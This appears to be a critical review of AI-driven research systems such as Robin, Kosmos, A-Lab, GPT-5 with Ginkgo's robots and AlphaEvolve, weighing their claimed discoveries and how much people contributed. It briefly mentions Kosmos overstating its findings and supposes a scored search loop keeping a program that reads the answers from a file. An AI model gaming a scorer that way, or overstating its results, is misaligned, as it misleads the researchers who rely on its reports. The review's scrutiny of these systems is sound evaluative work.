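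1. Robin wrote general questions about the disease and sent them to Crow, a literature-search program. Using 151 papers, it proposed ten possible disease mechanisms and a laboratory test for each.
2. A language model compared the ten proposals in pairs. The winner was to increase phagocytosis in RPE cells.
3. Crow went through about 400 more papers, and Robin proposed 30 existing drugs. Falcon, a slower and more thorough search program, wrote a report on each, and a second tournament ranked them.
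4. Researchers took the top candidates from the ranking and tested them on cells.
5. Finch, a program that writes and runs its own analysis code, processed the measurements. Its results vary from run to run, so Robin can start ten analyses of the same data and look for a consensus.
6. Robin used the results to propose a follow-up experiment and a second list of drugs, and the researchers tested ten of these.

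In the first round, a laboratory compound called Y-27632 increased phagocytosis. It blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton. Robin recommended measuring gene activity in the treated cells, and Finch found that the gene for ABCA1, a pump that removes fats from cells, was three times as active. In the second round, the best candidate was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

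The measured effect of ripasudil depends on who did the analysis. In Finch's analysis, the drug increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold compared with cells that got only the solvent, while a human analysis of the experiment gave 1.75-fold. The only difference in method described in the preprint is that the human analyst also subtracted background fluorescence, which was reportedly minimal. Both analyses showed an improvement, but a 75% increase is much less striking than a 650% increase. Running Finch ten times would not necessarily reveal an error, because all ten runs could share it.

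The claim that ripasudil beat Y-27632 is also weakly supported, because the researchers used the highest concentration they found in the literature for each drug, 100 micromolar for ripasudil and 20 micromolar for Y-27632. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need more doses and longer exposure.

The sources disagree on how many drugs were tested. The preprint gives five candidates in the first round, but the announcement by Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, gives ten. The preprint's list of materials contains 20 candidates, counting one combination as a single candidate, so ten in each round seems more likely. As with Co-Scientist's triple combinations, the best of so many results probably overstates the real effect. But two drugs that block the same enzyme both worked, which would be an odd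 coincidence if the effect were only noise.

### How new is the drug, and how well tested?

Other researchers had already suggested ROCK blockers for the "wet" form of macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. They had also shown that Y-27632 helps RPE cells with phagocytosis, and Robin's literature search had found a paper with this result. The new step was to connect this with the dry form of the disease and then pick a drug with a safety record in the eye.

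FutureHouse knows of no earlier proposal to use ripasudil this way. Its team told The Scientist, in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, that the idea would have been very hard to reach without the system but was not a "move-37" moment, a reference to a famously surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo. That seems fair, because ripasudil, like Co-Scientist's liver drugs, was a good lead that a well-read specialist could have found, though apparently none had.

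The evidence still comes from cells in dishes. Robin had recommended feeding the cells fragments of real photoreceptors, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because they already had them. They exposed the cells to the drug for one hour and then to the beads for three hours, whereas the disease develops over years. In May 2026, Rodriques and colleagues reported a further test in RPE stem cells taken directly from human tissue. They also highlighted a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily clock and has never been given to a person. Nature Asia notes that both candidates would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

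### Robin's record

Rodriques and colleagues say that people carried out the physical experiments, but "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". *Put the lab in the loop*, a summary of the work, similarly limits the human input to naming diseases and running the experiments. The preprint's own methods section shows that people did more than that:

| Stage | Robin | People |
|---|---|---|
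| Question | Picked the mechanism to target from its own ten proposals | Chose the disease and built the system to look for drugs |
| Hypothesis | Proposed and ranked 30 drugs, then a second set | Supplied the preferences behind the ranking; picked candidates from the top of it |
| Choice of experiment | Suggested the phagocytosis test and the gene-activity follow-up | Swapped the photoreceptor fragments for beads; set the doses and wrote the protocols |
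| Execution | Nothing in the laboratory | All laboratory work |
| Analysis | Processed and interpreted the measurements | Wrote Finch's prompts; prepared the raw gene sequences; repeated the analysis |
| What to report or try next | Proposed the second round | Decided to run it, when to stop and what to publish |

The ranking in the hypothesis row is automatic, but it partly reflects human preferences. Before Robin's tournaments could work as intended, human experts compared pairs of its drug proposals. Ghareeb and colleagues gave these choices to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which turned them into instructions for the judge. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten. When shown a pair again, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts.

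In the version of Robin used for the experiments, a language model decided which tool to call next. It almost always called the tools in the same order. To make the system more stable and easier to use, the developers replaced it with a notebook that runs the steps in a fixed sequence. Freedom to choose the next tool therefore contributed very little to finding ripasudil, and LawZero's scaffold code could follow the same sequence. Finch, however, still decides how to analyse each dataset.

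### The Virtual Lab: two promising nanobodies out of 92

The Virtual Lab, from Stanford University and the research institute Biohub, gives people more chances to intervene. In the paper *The Virtual Lab*, one language model plays the principal investigator and others play specialists, such as a chemist, a computer scientist and a critic. The models discuss the plan in team meetings and work on specific tasks in individual meetings, while a human researcher gives high-level feedback.

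The project was to design nanobodies, small antibody fragments, that would bind to recent variants of SARS-CoV-2. The agents started from four existing nanobodies and built a pipeline from three existing programs. ESM, a language model trained on protein sequences, suggested mutations. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how each mutant would attach to the virus's spike protein, and Rosetta estimated how strongly it would bind.

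John Pak's laboratory at Biohub tested the pipeline's 92 designs, and two (about 2%) showed particular promise against new strains, according to Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food*. These two bound better to the JN.1 or KP.3 variant while still binding strongly to the original virus. To know whether 2% is good, one would need to test 92 mutants picked by ESM alone or by a protein engineer. Stronger binding also doesn't prove that a nanobody would protect anyone from infection.

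Stanford University (2025) emphasises that the AI team needed only a few days. The three programs that proposed and scored the mutations are predictors with no research goals. The language models contributed the plan and the code that connected these programs. Swanson, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, call the system "an AI-human research collaboration". That is more accurate than the headlines about AI scientists, because people chose the problem, commented on the plans, made the proteins and measured the binding.

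### Kosmos: twelve hours alone with a dataset

In November 2025 FutureHouse's commercial spinout, Edison Scientific, released Kosmos as the successor to Robin (Rodriques and Hinks (2025), *Kosmos*). A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and an objective, and it works for up to 12 hours, during which nobody can steer it. It does no laboratory work and proposes none during a run.

In the technical report *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that starts up to ten tasks in parallel in each cycle, some analysing data and others searching the literature. To keep track of this work, Kosmos stores summaries of the results in what they call a world model and uses them to choose the next tasks. This world model is essentially a well-organised shared notebook, unlike the one in LawZero's design.

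In an average run, Kosmos performs 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, writing 42,000 lines of code and reading 1,500 papers. It then produces three or four accounts of possible discoveries, each containing about 25 claims. Every claim links to the code or paper it is based on.

To measure accuracy, the developers took 102 statements from three reports and asked experts to check them. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had relied on. They counted a statement as correct if they could reproduce it themselves or find support for it in the literature. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

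| Type of statement | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

At this rate, about five of the 25 claims in a typical account would be wrong. Interpretations are the least reliable, and they are usually what a scientist most wants from such a report. The sample included only 19 interpretations, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and their evaluators found that it often overstated its claims. A calibrated probability beside each claim, of the kind LawZero wants to produce, would at least help readers decide which claims to check first.

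Edison also advertises that one Kosmos run does about six months of a scientist's work, the average estimate of seven academic groups that worked with the company. A second estimate, of 4.1 months, assumes 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for each analysis. But a specialist wouldn't read 1,500 papers to answer one of these questions, so the number of papers and the hours partly reflect how much Kosmos does rather than how much it achieves. Someone must also spend time finding and checking the valuable claims.

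### How many of its findings were new?

Mitchener and colleagues present seven findings. Three reproduce results that human researchers had already reached, and they describe the other four as new contributions. The label covers quite different things:

- Two of the four add support to existing findings. In one, Kosmos identified the protein SOD2 as possibly protecting the heart from scarring. The user had told it which statistical packages to use, and human researchers analysing the same data had also put SOD2 first.
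- One is a new use of a known statistical method, to estimate at what point in Alzheimer's disease a particular process in neurons begins to fail.
- One is a possible mechanism of brain ageing that the researchers who had collected the data had not noticed.

The last example is the best case for letting the system follow its own results. Kosmos analyzed data from mice of different ages to find out why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where Alzheimer's damage appears early, are so vulnerable. It found that as these neurons aged, they made less of one flippase, an enzyme that keeps certain fat molecules on the inner side of the cell's membrane. It then checked whether other flippases made up for the loss and found that nine of them were declining too. It proposed that the fat molecules therefore end up on the outside of the cell, where they act as an "eat-me" signal to the brain's immune cells.

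People found the same pattern, though weaker, in another group's mouse data, and a similar trend in human brain tissue. These are all measurements of gene activity, so to confirm the mechanism, someone would have to show that the fat molecules move and that immune cells then remove the neurons.

Some of the statistics make Kosmos's reproductions look more impressive than they are. In a study of brain cooling in mice, its figures for the 15 most changed molecules matched the original team's almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998. But both used the same measurements, so the match mainly shows that Kosmos did the calculations correctly. Kosmos also identified nucleotide metabolism as the most affected process, which was harder.

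An outside test had mixed results. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, checked three hypotheses that Kosmos had produced from public data on radiation biology:

- Kosmos had proposed that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through the p53 gene. The correlation went the other way, in only four cell lines, and 76% of randomly chosen sets of genes did at least as well.
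- It had proposed two genes as predictors of how breast cancer cells respond. OGT did no better than many random genes. CDO1 did better than 99.6% of them.
- It had proposed a 12-gene score for predicting the return of prostate cancer. The score ranked patients better than most random scores, but the difference in risk between high and low scores was not unusual.

Nusrat and Nusrat count this as one success, one failure and one uncertain result. Even the success needs caution, because Kosmos could search all the genes before naming CDO1. In a dataset of 20,000 genes, about 80 would correlate as strongly as CDO1 did. The literature may have given Kosmos a good reason to choose CDO1 over the other 79, but only new data can show whether the finding holds, and the audit used the same data as Kosmos.

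| Stage | Kosmos | People |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Broke the objective into tasks | Set the objective |
| Hypothesis | Proposed and revised explanations | Sometimes supplied the starting theory or method |
| Choice of experiment | Chose every analysis and literature search | Had designed the experiments that produced the data |
| Execution | Wrote and ran the analysis code | Collected, cleaned and labelled the data |
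| Analysis | Interpreted the results | Judged the claims and tested some on other datasets |
| What to report or try next | Chose the next tasks and when to stop | Picked the findings worth publishing |

For three of the seven findings, earlier runs had gone in different directions depending on how people had prepared the data. Separate runs on the same data may also produce conflicting results. The seven findings were therefore selected from a larger number of attempts, as were Sakana's workshop papers.

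### A-Lab: when the robots' results needed a second look

Chemists had a similar argument about novelty two years earlier, over A-Lab, a system at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that makes inorganic powders. Software chooses a recipe based on published ones, robots mix and heat the ingredients, and an X-ray instrument measures the product. Other software identifies the product from the X-ray pattern. If the recipe fails, an active-learning program proposes another.

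In 2023 the team reported in *Nature* that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, in 17 days of independent operation. This work did not use the language model agents of later systems. The initial recipes produced 35 of the 41 compounds, and only six needed the closed loop's active-learning program.

Critics soon disputed that A-Lab's materials were new, and Chemistry World reported on an analysis which concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. One objection was that many of the supposedly new, ordered compounds were really known, disordered ones. Two metals in a crystal may occupy separate positions (order) or be mixed at random over the same ones (disorder), and the X-ray patterns can be hard to tell apart.

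Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project with Yan Zeng, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. But he conceded that a person could analyze the X-ray data better, as VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reported.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later explained in their *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data, then re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. This leaves 36 compounds from 57 targets, a success rate of 63%. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the same count in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*.

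A-Lab usually made what it set out to make, which is a considerable achievement in robotics, but the headline claim of discovery was wrong. Xu and colleagues distinguish between a robot doing what the protocol intended, a result changing the next experiment, and a record being good enough to support a scientific claim. A-Lab was strong on the first, did some of the second, and needed people for the third.

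### GPT-5 and Ginkgo: the model designs, the robots mix

The best-documented recent laboratory of this kind connects GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robots in Boston. OpenAI announced the result in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026). Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a tube, using an extract of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. The mixture also needs DNA that encodes the protein, plus salts, sugars, amino acids and other ingredients, and small changes in the amounts can affect the yield a lot.

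Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that GPT-5 tried to minimize the cost per gram of a standard fluorescent protein. Each design specified 78 mixtures on a plate with 384 small wells. A program checked that the robots could carry out the design, and the robots then mixed and incubated the reactions and measured the fluorescence. GPT-5 received the data before designing more plates.

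After six rounds over six months, the best recipe cost $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, from Olsen and colleagues in 2025. It also yielded 27% more protein, 3.04 grams per litre against 2.39. Only two of the 480 plates GPT-5 designed had serious design flaws, partly because the checking program had already rejected invalid designs. To allow for these rejections, the team generated twice as many designs as it needed.

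The result is real, but the experiment doesn't reveal how much of it was due to GPT-5, because people kept improving other things along the way:

| Round | Plates | What GPT-5 had to work with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | Only its own knowledge; staff then changed several stock solutions to make the measurements less noisy |
| 1 | 32 | The results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | Extra ingredients, which it had suggested and staff had bought |
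| 3 | 48 | Internet access, a computer, more detailed data and Olsen's paper; staff also introduced a better cell extract and a new DNA template |
| 4 | 62 | Much the same as in round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | A new scoring system for choosing among its designs, which human experts had written |

Performance jumped in round 3, when almost everything changed at once. Smith and colleagues attribute the gain to all of these changes together.

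Olsen's recipe costs $1,676 per litre of mixture and GPT-5's about $1,283, a saving of $393. By the published figures, only around $64 of that comes from cheaper salts, sugars and other reagents. The rest comes from using less cell extract and less DNA, the two most expensive ingredients. Ginkgo's standard protocol dispensed fixed amounts of both into every well, so GPT-5 apparently did not choose these reductions. It did find mixtures that gave a high yield despite the smaller amounts.

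Part of the higher yield may come from Ginkgo's extract. The $698 is calculated from Olsen's published data, and Smith and colleagues do not report making Olsen's recipe with their own extract, although this would have been an easy control for a laboratory that tested tens of thousands of mixtures. The final comparison also relied on tests that people did by hand in small tubes. In the 384-well plates, where GPT-5 searched for recipes, the $422 recipe produced only 0.29 grams per litre, compared with an estimated 0.25 for Olsen's.

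GPT-5's suggestions for new ingredients are the best evidence that its scientific knowledge helped. Before it had access to Olsen's paper, it proposed several ingredients that had made the paper's recipe cheap, including ribose and simpler building blocks for RNA. Some of its other suggestions also ended up in the best recipes. LawZero's Explainer and Predictor might be able to contribute in the same way.

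| Stage | GPT-5 and robots | People |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Nothing | Chose the process, the test protein and the goal of lower cost |
| Hypothesis | Suggested ingredients and explained why they might help | Bought those that were available; supplied Olsen's paper |
| Choice of experiment | Designed the mixtures on every plate | Fixed the plate layout, the controls, the permitted ingredients and their limits |
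| Execution | Mixed, incubated and measured the reactions | Wrote the robots' protocols; made the extract; loaded materials; did the tube tests |
| Analysis | Looked for patterns and wrote notebook entries | Traced and fixed noisy measurements; checked GPT-5's conclusions |
| What to report or try next | Designed each new round | Changed the tools and materials between rounds; chose recipes to retest; published |

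The recipe may not transfer well to other proteins. When the team tried one of the top mixtures on 12 others, only six reached a level visible in a standard test.

### What would a standard optimiser have done?

Bayesian optimisation is a standard way to adjust the amounts in a mixture to improve one number, and King lists it among the usual ways of choosing experiments in self-driving laboratories. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the next mixture by weighing a high predicted score against the chance to learn something. It needs no language model. Smith and colleagues do not report running such an optimiser on their robots, so we cannot tell from their data whether GPT-5 did better.

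An optimiser would probably have been a serious rival. In 2020 Borkowski and colleagues used active learning to search about four million possible mixtures for cell-free synthesis, and increased the yield more than thirtyfold over their starting mixture. Smith and colleagues argue that the scale and speed of their work would not have been possible without a laboratory driven by a language model. But the robots provided the speed, and they would have mixed an optimiser's recipes just as fast. An optimiser could not have read Olsen's paper or suggested buying ribose, but once people had put ribose on the list, it could have worked out how much to add. A fair test would have given both methods the same ingredients and half the plates each.

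Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, ran a test of this kind on a much simpler task. A robot mixed red, yellow and blue food colouring with water to match the light absorption of a target mixture. A Bayesian optimiser or an agent based on Claude Opus 5 chose each mixture, with 48 attempts per target. The agent could write and run code but was not told that the task was about colour.

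| Target | Attempts needed by the optimiser | Attempts needed by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 |

The agent won on all three targets, but each method had only one run per target, and the optimiser started slowly, with 12 random mixtures. The agent started with five well-chosen ones: equal parts of all the liquids, then each liquid on its own. On the first two targets the agent won by 11 attempts, which is about the number of random mixtures the optimiser tried. A better starting set might have closed much of that gap, but it would not necessarily have let the optimiser succeed on the third target.

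The agent also tried several formulas to describe how the amounts affected the measurements, including straight lines and curves common in chemistry, whereas the optimiser used one general-purpose model throughout. The ability to try different formulas is probably an advantage of a language model that can write code. But the agent was no more autonomous than the optimiser, because both ran for about four hours without human intervention.

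By contrast, an earlier study, *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025), found that standard statistical methods consistently did better than language models at choosing genes to alter and molecules to examine. The models did just as well when the researchers shuffled the experimental results at random, which means they relied on what they already knew and learned nothing from the feedback. Qin's agent clearly did use its results, but it was a newer model, had tools for fitting them, and worked on a problem with only four ingredients.

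Combining a language model with Bayesian optimisation may work better than using either alone. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a study in which a language model's hypotheses gave Bayesian optimisation a better start, although the language model alone did as well or better in some settings. In another study, an agent that could adjust a Bayesian optimiser during the search beat both a language model and a standard optimiser used alone. For the Ginkgo task, the obvious combination would have been for GPT-5 to suggest the ingredients and an optimiser to set the amounts.

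## Comparisons that separate autonomy from the other features

The teams behind these laboratory projects wanted results, and they changed models, tools and human help along the way. To measure what autonomy contributed, a researcher would have to repeat one project many times and change only who decides the next step.

### What a fair test needs

Every run would use the same base model, tools, task and amount of computing. The runs would fall into four groups:

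| Group | Who decides the next step | What a comparison with the autonomous group would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The system | – |
| Approval only | A person, who approves every step unchanged after a realistic wait | The effect of waiting |
| Expert | A person, who can change or reject any step | The effect of waiting and expertise together |
| Fixed order | Ordinary code, which runs the steps in a preset order | The value of letting the system choose |

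If both groups get the same amount of computing, the approval-only group takes as many steps as the autonomous group but finishes later, while under the same deadline it takes fewer steps. A good test would include both comparisons, since some laboratories are limited mainly by money and others by time.

The judges should not know which group a result came from, and the researchers should count every run, including those that crashed or that the expert stopped. If human decisions cut the share of failed projects from 35% to 20%, for example, the researchers would need about 140 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

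*SciΠvot* (2026) lists three contributors to research quality: the model's capability, the system built around it, and human scientific judgement. Published comparisons often fail to separate them. A developer may compare a new scaffold on a new model with an older system on an older model, even though a new model alone can raise scores, as it did for Sakana AI. Some developers report only their successes, which hides the search and selection behind them. Readers often take "multi-agent" to mean "autonomous". A system can also get credit for an expert's selection, for example when oncologists pick five drugs from its list of thirty.

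Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoResearchClaw* that their research pipeline outperforms version 2 of The AI Scientist by 54.7% on 25 machine-learning topics. That figure includes the effect of human help, because their pipeline received expert guidance at several points and The AI Scientist received none. Without guidance, their pipeline scored 0.596 against 0.419, a lead of 42%. Both systems ran on the same model, GPT-5.3-codex, with the same time limit for each experiment, so the 42% isolates the effect of the scaffold fairly well, although the same team built the benchmark and AI judges did the scoring.

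### Who had the idea

In 2024 Chenglei Si's group at Stanford asked experts to rate research ideas about language models without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. The system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it searched the literature, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The experts rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones.

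In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the group tested whether the ideas worked. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea. Of the 43 ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the AI system. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the core method. Another 58 experts reviewed the projects blind.

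| Score, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. After execution, the human ideas scored higher on every measure, but none of these leads is statistically significant when the reviews are averaged by project. Most of the leads become significant if all 181 reviews are treated as separate data points. However, the four or five reviews of each project are not independent of each other, so the analysis by project is safer.

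Si and colleagues suggest that reviewers of a proposal have to guess at its results and miss weaknesses that an experiment would expose. The tournament may have made this worse, because the most attractive of 4,000 ideas will tend to look better than they are.

This experiment isolates the effect of an idea's source. It doesn't test autonomy, because people carried out every project. The result is also a reason for caution about any ranking of untested hypotheses, including Co-Scientist's Elo ratings and the probabilities that LawZero's Predictor would give. A set of completed projects like this one would be a good test of the Predictor if it estimated each idea's chance of success before anyone ran the experiments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and newer ones may produce better ideas.

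### More agents or more computing?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one kind the agents worked separately, in another they debated, and in the other two a coordinator directed them. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and kept the prompts, tools and total number of steps the same. The table gives the change in average score when a team replaced the single agent.

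| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents, since one can read company filings while another reads the news, but crafting an object in Minecraft divides poorly. A single agent looks up the recipe, places the blocks and crafts the object. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that all of them could already see, and only the third did useful work. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

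This comparison isolates the effect of coordination. No version involved a person, so a team of five agents was no more autonomous than one agent working alone. None of the tasks was scientific research.

A later paper, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), compared single agents with teams given the same number of "thinking tokens", the pieces of text a model generates while reasoning. On questions that require combining several facts, single agents did as well as teams or better. Tran and Kiela explain this using information theory. When one agent summarises its material for another, the summary can lose information about the original but cannot add any. Teams can catch up if a single agent makes poor use of a long text, or if the teams get more computing. Tran and Kiela conclude that many reported advantages of teams come from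 computing that earlier comparisons did not account for.

Developers can often merge a team of agents into one. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes turning each specialist agent into a skill, a set of instructions that a single model consults when needed. The single model performed nearly as well as the team and used far fewer tokens, until it had too many similar skills to choose between them reliably. Co-Scientist's seven agents may therefore matter less than its computing and web search, which would be consistent with its ablations.

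### Search with an automatic scorer

Some research problems come with a score that a computer can calculate, such as the error of a forecast. Google has two systems for these problems. AlphaEvolve dates from 2025. *Nature* published the paper on the other, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), in May 2026. Both repeat a short loop:

1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program or other code, and an evaluator that calculates the score.
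2. A language model receives an earlier program and writes a changed version.
3. The scaffold runs the new version and scores it.
4. A fixed rule decides which versions to keep and which to change next, favouring high scores but leaving room for variety.

AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and imitates natural selection (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). It can divide the population into separate "islands" so that one early success does not take over the whole population (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). ERA arranges its programs in a tree and can return to an older branch when a line of changes stops producing better programs.

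Keeping partial successes can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a good program needs three separate improvements, and each attempt has a 5% chance of finding any given one. A model that starts from scratch every time has to find all three in the same attempt, which takes 8,000 attempts on average. A loop that looks for one improvement at a time and keeps each one it finds needs about 60.

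AlphaEvolve matched or beat the best known solution on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and set a new record on about 20%, according to a summary by the independent researcher Travis Smith in *The Little Scientist* (2026). One record was a faster way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in 56 years. This work also took considerable human effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

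In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) first tested ERA on 16 data-science competitions. ERA did much better than the best of 1,000 separate calls to a language model, which suggests that building on earlier attempts helped. Adding standard expert advice to the prompt raised the scores further.

ERA was also applied to forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions. Its average error over the 2024–25 season was 26, against 29 for the combined forecast that US health officials use. But this was a retrospective test on data available in May 2025, whereas the competing teams had submitted their forecasts week by week.

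The most informative ERA experiment varied the source of the ideas. The task was to combine single-cell measurements of gene activity from different laboratories, removing differences caused by equipment or procedure but keeping biological ones. ERA optimised its programs on one dataset, and the researchers compared them with published methods on other datasets.

| Source of the idea in the prompt | Programs that beat every published method |
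|---|---|
| A published method, or no idea at all | 6 of 11 |
| A combination of two of those | 29 of 55 |
| Gemini Deep Research, a literature-search tool | 4 of 9 |
| Co-Scientist | 1 of 12 |

The best program scored 14% higher than the best published method. Part of its advantage came from combining two published methods, a combination ERA found on its 429th attempt. In this experiment, published ideas were a much better starting point than Co-Scientist's proposals, although twelve proposals are too few to generalize from.

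### Does the loop need to be clever?

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares such a loop, ShinkaEvolve, with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems. ShinkaEvolve is an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve. Asking a model for a fresh solution each time matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and asking while also showing the model earlier attempts did so on six. The second method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems, probably with less computing and less expert knowledge.

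Smith's own system made a language model follow the scientific method. For every change to a program, the model had to state a hypothesis, predict the score, write the code, run it and explain any difference between the predicted and actual scores. When progress stalled, a second agent proposed a radically different approach. The system wrote a program that finds short DNA patterns to which certain proteins bind. The program was more accurate than a standard tool on the main benchmark and eleven times faster.

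Smith then tested ten versions of the loop under a preregistered plan. Seven failed to beat single attempts from the same model and prompt. The full system did worse than those single attempts and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version was a minimal loop that gave the model only the problem, the required format and the last attempt.

This seems to contradict the ERA result, but the winner was still a loop that built on earlier work. Feedback may help most when a good solution takes many steps, and much less when the model can write one straight away. Smith concludes that automated research consists of sampling, selecting and remixing what the model learned in training. One task is too little evidence for such a broad claim, but it is good evidence that a system can carry out every step of research without getting better results.

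These experiments isolate the search method, the feedback and the source of ideas, but not autonomy, because no version stopped to wait for a person.

In *Gemini for Science*, Kohli and Matias call a Google tool built from ERA and AlphaEvolve "an agentic research engine". By LawZero's three pillars, the language model in such a loop provides intelligence, but the affordances are narrow because the system can only write programs for the scaffold to run. The loop as a whole pursues a goal, because it keeps whatever raises the score. That goal is written in code, so it counts as explicit agency, which LawZero allows, but LawZero would object to any implicit agency in the language model.

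LawZero could therefore use the loop if another component wrote the programs, but selecting programs by score is risky. If a forecasting program could read the correct answers from a file, it would get a perfect score and the loop would keep it. Li (2026) points out in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* that success in this kind of search shows that a program meets the stated test, but meeting the test does not automatically explain anything about nature.

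### Changing how much people decide

The Agents4Science conference, held online in October 2025, required an AI system as the main author of every paper. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, by the organisers Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), reports that 48 of 253 complete submissions were accepted. Authors reported how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages. Papers with at least 95% AI work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of acceptances.

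By these figures, the organisers accepted about 12% of the almost fully automated papers and 21% of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten. The much larger group of papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage did about as well as the rest, with 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of acceptances. The authors also chose how much to contribute, so those who left almost everything to AI may have cared less about the paper or checked it less carefully. The conference data therefore do not isolate the effect of autonomy, though they are a useful record of what people do when AI leads. Human authors contributed more to hypotheses and experimental design than to analysis and writing.

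In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran an experiment on human decisions in a system that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to do social-science research with existing data, such as health surveys. A person chooses the research question, reviews the method for inferring cause and effect, and decides whether to publish. Three experts checked the results for critical failures without knowing which version of the system had produced each one.

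In the main comparison, 72% of the fully automatic runs failed and only 16% of the runs with human decisions did. But the automatic version also let the model write its own code for processing data, while the other used fixed code. A smaller experiment separated the two changes:

| Failed runs | With human decisions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code processes the data | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| The model writes the code | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

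The runs compared in each row differ only in whether they included human decisions, which makes this the closest of these studies to a fair test. Across both rows, 13 of 40 runs failed with human decisions and 21 of 40 failed without them. This is encouraging for human oversight, but the samples are small, and chance would produce a gap this large about 12% of the time.

The definition of failure also favours the human side. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the person refused to publish a flawed study, so someone who rejected every study would have a perfect record. In one run, a study of rural health insurance in China compared groups that had already been developing differently before the insurance began, but the run did not count as a failure because the person rejected the study.

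In the main experiment, the experts found the method for inferring cause unconvincing in 35 of the 100 runs with human decisions, but only 16 runs counted as failures. The failure count therefore omitted at least 19 weak studies, presumably because the person had stopped them. The number of runs with a convincing method is a better measure of useful output. It rose from 31 to 65, but this large gain combines the effects of human decisions and fixed code.

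Ding and colleagues warn that developers often present a human in the loop as a safeguard without testing whether the person catches errors. Zhu's team tested the outcome but did not measure how long the person spent on each decision or whether someone else would have decided differently.

Liu's team varied human involvement more finely, running their pipeline on ten machine-learning topics with seven schedules of expert input scripted in advance. Their reported percentages exclude runs that produced no valid paper, so the table counts all ten topics.

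| Schedule | Stages with input | Valid papers | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | 0 | 8 | 2 |
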